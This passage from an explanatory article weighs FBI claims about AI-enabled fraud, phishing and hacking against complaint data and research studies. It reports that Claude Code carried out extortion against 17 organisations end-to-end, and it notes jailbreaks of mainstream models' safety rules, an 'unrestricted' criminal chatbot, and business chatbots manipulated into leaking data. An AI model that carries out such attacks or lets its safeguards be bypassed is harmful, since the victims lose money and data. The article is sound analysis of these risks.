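Investment fraud made up at least 71% of the AI-related losses. The crimes that Vorndran described in most detail accounted for much less. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. Business email compromise involving AI cost about $30 million, not much more than the finance worker at Arup paid out in a single case.

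These figures could be too high or too low. The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information in it refers to AI, so the criminal may not have used any. For example, someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading" company might mention AI even if the fraudsters used only a website and a telephone. Such complaints could inflate the figure for investment fraud in particular.

The figures also leave out victims who never realise they were talking to a chatbot or hearing a cloned voice, and people who never report their losses. The FBI argued that the gap between AI-related investment losses and the $8.6 billion total shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap alone doesn't show this, because much of the remaining fraud may not have used AI. The voice experiments are better evidence that people fail to recognise AI.

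The new figures also allow a rough check of Vorndran's claim that these fakes hit the elderly hardest. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported 39% of the losses. Their share of the losses from all complaints was similar, at 37%, so older people lose a lot to online crime whether or not AI is involved.

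## Does AI make phishing, malware and ransomware easier?

Criminals who clone a voice or fake a video call usually want the victim to hand over money at once. Phishing is often a step towards a later crime, because a stolen password can let a hacker into an organisation's network. The FBI's warnings about hacking covered three tasks: writing a message that deceives someone, writing malicious code, and carrying out a whole attack that ends in a demand for money. Each task needs its own evidence, because a chatbot could be excellent at writing deceptive messages but useless at carrying out a whole attack.

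The FBI was most confident about AI's role in phishing messages. On 8 May 2024, its San Francisco office warned of an "escalating threat" from criminals using AI for phishing and scams. According to Redwood City Pulse, the office said these messages addressed specific recipients and had "proper grammar and spelling", which made them more likely to work. KnowBe4, which sells security training, quoted the FBI as saying that AI enhances "schemes that attackers already use". The office also said criminals were using both public and custom-made AI tools.

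The bureau was less sure about code. The official on the July 2023 press call admitted that AI was "still imperfect" at writing it. But The Record also quoted the official as saying that AI had helped more sophisticated criminals "create novel attacks". This went further than Wray's later claim that the best hackers were so far only getting faster.

Cynthia Kaiser, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's Cyber Division, made a more modest claim in June 2024. According to The Washington Times (2024), Kaiser said hackers were "becoming at least mildly better", with beginners reaching an intermediate level and experts becoming more efficient. Neither Kaiser nor the official on the press call claimed that AI could carry out a ransomware attack from start to finish.

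### Do more people click on AI-written emails?

Researchers can test phishing by sending people harmless emails and counting how many click on the link. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an experiment with 112 people, 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on the link in emails written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For emails that people had designed using the psychology of deception, 69% to 79% clicked.

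A year later, AI seemed to have caught up with human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 people into four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got clicks from 12% of recipients, emails by human experts 54%, fully automated AI emails 54%, and AI emails that a person had checked 56%. However, the AI tool researched each target online and wrote to them individually, while the experts sent one email to their whole group, so the study compared tailored AI emails with a good human mass mailing. Each group had only about 25 people, so a single click changed its result by about four percentage points.

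The best evidence now comes from a German university. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) tested four kinds of phishing email on 7,741 employees. For the personalised AI version, software searched the web for each person's address, summarised the results and wrote an email based on them. A senior researcher did the same by hand for 100 people, with five minutes to research each person and two to write the email.

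| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by hand | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the first row, because they divide by emails sent there and by emails delivered in the others.)

AI made no real difference to the generic emails. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) also compared AI-written and human-written phishing, in an earlier experiment on about 9,000 employees of a public university. Czybik and colleagues summarise it as showing that AI could match people. The human emails in these experiments came from people who could write properly, whereas the FBI was worried about criminals who can't, so the results don't refute the San Francisco office's point about grammar.

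Personalisation mattered more, though less than it appears to in the table. Employees with no public information online could receive only generic emails, and they may differ from colleagues who had some. The researchers therefore also sent generic emails to 600 people who had public information. Of those who got the AI-written version, 5.6% to 7.6% clicked on it, depending on how much information about them was public. On this fairer comparison, personalising the email less than doubled the click rate.

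The human researcher still beat the AI by a wide margin. With only 99 emails delivered, the true rate for handwritten ones could be from about 16% to 34%, but even the low end is well above 10%. Czybik and colleagues also used weaker AI than they could have. They ran small models on their own computers, assuming that a criminal would avoid leaving traces with a company such as OpenAI, but ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets in a small trial. The university had also told all employees to expect phishing emails, which probably lowered every figure in the table.

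More information about a target did not always help. People with the most public information clicked about half as often as the others, apparently because the models paraphrased long profiles into vaguer emails. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed AI-written phishing emails to 180 US workers. The share who said they would click rose from 31.9% when the email named only their workplace to 43.0% when it also mentioned their job, a colleague and a shared project. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious, as did requests that would normally arrive another way, such as through Teams. The workers knew the emails were fake, so the percentages can be used to compare emails but not to predict how many people would click at work.

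### Why a worse email can make more money

The AI emails in the German experiment cost about three cents each. Heiding and colleagues estimated that theirs cost four cents each, and found that doing the same research and writing by hand took 34 minutes per target. A criminal may therefore prefer AI even if a person would write a better email.

The profit from a phishing campaign is *n* × (*r* × *v* − *c*), where *n* is the number of emails, *r* is the share of recipients who pay, *v* is the average payment and *c* is the cost of each email. The numbers in this table are invented, and are for a campaign of 1,000 emails with an average payment of $500.

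| Invented example | Cost per email | Share who pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | $4.00 | 1% | $1,000 |
| Same quality, but cheaper | $0.04 | 1% | $4,960 |
| Same cost, but more convincing | $4.00 | 2% | $6,000 |
| Much cheaper, but less convincing | $0.04 | 0.4% | $1,960 |

Cheaper emails can save the criminal at most the $4,000 they used to cost, while a higher response rate brings in more money from every mailing. But the lower cost also makes it worthwhile to target people who are less likely to pay. At $4 per email, one recipient in 125 must pay for the criminal to break even, compared with one in 12,500 at four cents. In the last row, the AI emails work less than half as well as the handwritten ones, roughly the gap in the German experiment, but still make almost twice the profit.

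Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when it targets large audiences. That estimate is probably too high, because after a victim clicks, somebody still has to use the stolen password, move the money and avoid arrest. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) argue in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that this "boring" work often stops a criminal business from growing.

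### Do beginners write malware with AI?

Hughes and colleagues found little sign of the beginners Wray had warned about, unskilled people whom AI had made into capable hackers. They studied criminals' discussions of AI in a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Most discussion of AI tools for crime consisted of requests for free access, speculation, and complaints that the code didn't work without expert help. People who could already program found AI useful, but mainly to do ordinary programming faster, often for their day jobs. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability (a flaw in software that an attacker can use).

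They also found little successful use of the custom-made criminal chatbots that the San Francisco office had mentioned. The apparent developers of one well-known chatbot admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Getting around the safety rules of mainstream models had also become harder. From late 2024, forum users complained that new methods usually stopped working within days or a week.

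This research may miss some profitable uses of AI, because criminals who find them have good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that success would bring status on the forums, and that sellers would advertise it. This is convincing for tools that criminals sell, but less so for tools they keep to themselves. The study also leaves out organised gangs and government hackers, and quotes no posts from after 2025.

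The researchers explain the beginners' lack of interest much as Wray explained the growth of cybercrime to Congress. A beginner can already rent a service or copy a tested script, so an AI model that produces unreliable code is of little use. AI has made more difference to some romance scams and to work that was already automated, such as running fake social media accounts and manipulating search results.

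Criminals can also use AI to make the malware they rent out. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), from the company that makes the Claude models, includes a case in which somebody used AI to create ransomware and sold it as a service. Customers of such a service need neither programming skills nor AI. If AI lets more people become suppliers, beginners could benefit from it without using a chatbot, and a study of what beginners say about chatbots would not detect this effect.

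### Can AI carry out a whole attack?

The main case in Anthropic's report went far beyond faster programming. A hacker used Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, to steal data and extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) reported demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, though the amounts victims paid may be very different.

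Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". According to OODA Loop, he also said that one person could now do what might once have taken a team of sophisticated attackers. But he was describing what AI does for someone who is already "a sophisticated actor", so the case is better evidence that AI increases how much a capable criminal can do than that it makes a beginner capable.

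Anthropic is in a good position to know, since it can see how people use its models. But outsiders can't check most of the evidence, and Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments by criminals as a major trend. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, because the case was embarrassing for a company that promotes its safety work but also advertised Claude's abilities.

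*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested more directly whether AI helps beginners. The researchers ran it at RAND, a research organisation, for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, half with AI and half without. Almost nobody completed the more difficult attacks, with or without AI.

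On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and the technical group 1.4 times faster. This matches the pattern Wray described, in which the least skilled gain most, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. AI helped novices most with the first steps, perhaps because it gave them enough confidence to continue. Half of the people using AI had at least one request refused, which slowed them down.

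The trial supports Kaiser's "at least mildly better" more than Wray's leap from junior varsity to varsity. But it may already be out of date, because the participants used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and much stronger ones appeared within months of the trial's end.

### Have the best hackers got better?

Wray also predicted that AI would soon strengthen even the most skilled attackers. By spring 2026, at least one model could plausibly do this. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and considered it so good at hacking that it first gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software.

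Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw in software from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to take control or cause damage. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 tests, most of them about exploiting flaws, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty is large, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete one simulated attack on a whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise reports a significant improvement on attacks with many steps.

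Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than in a typical month of 2025, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the rise may partly reflect more searching. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla rated the model as good as an elite security researcher but said it had not discovered any new class of flaw.

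The easier such a model is to use, the more it could also help beginners. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes an unnamed person as saying that Mythos finds more than earlier models from "a weaker prompt", and so lowers the barrier to entry. If so, that weakens the conclusion Hughes and colleagues drew from older models, whose users needed to know what to ask.

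For Wray's prediction to come true, skilled criminals have to get hold of a capable model and use it. The rise in recorded flaws came from organisations securing their own software, so it is not evidence that attackers have improved. Attackers also have to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and Mythos Preview made its clearest advance in this step. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, companies would probably have to fix flaws much faster to avoid many more successful attacks.

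Some evidence suggests that skilled attackers already use AI, though mainly to do familiar things on a larger scale. Hughes and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on cyber-espionage groups that used AI coding assistants to run widely available tools automatically, and a rebuttal suggesting that these attempts often failed. This is closer to what Wray said experts were already doing in February 2024 than to what he predicted they would do next.

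Attackers may also benefit from the AI that companies install, even without having any of their own. According to Fox News, the official on the July 2023 press call predicted that criminals might use such systems for crime. Hughes and colleagues describe reports of people getting business chatbots to give away data or free services. They also cite reports suggesting that an AI model connected to a company's internal records could help an intruder reach confidential data.
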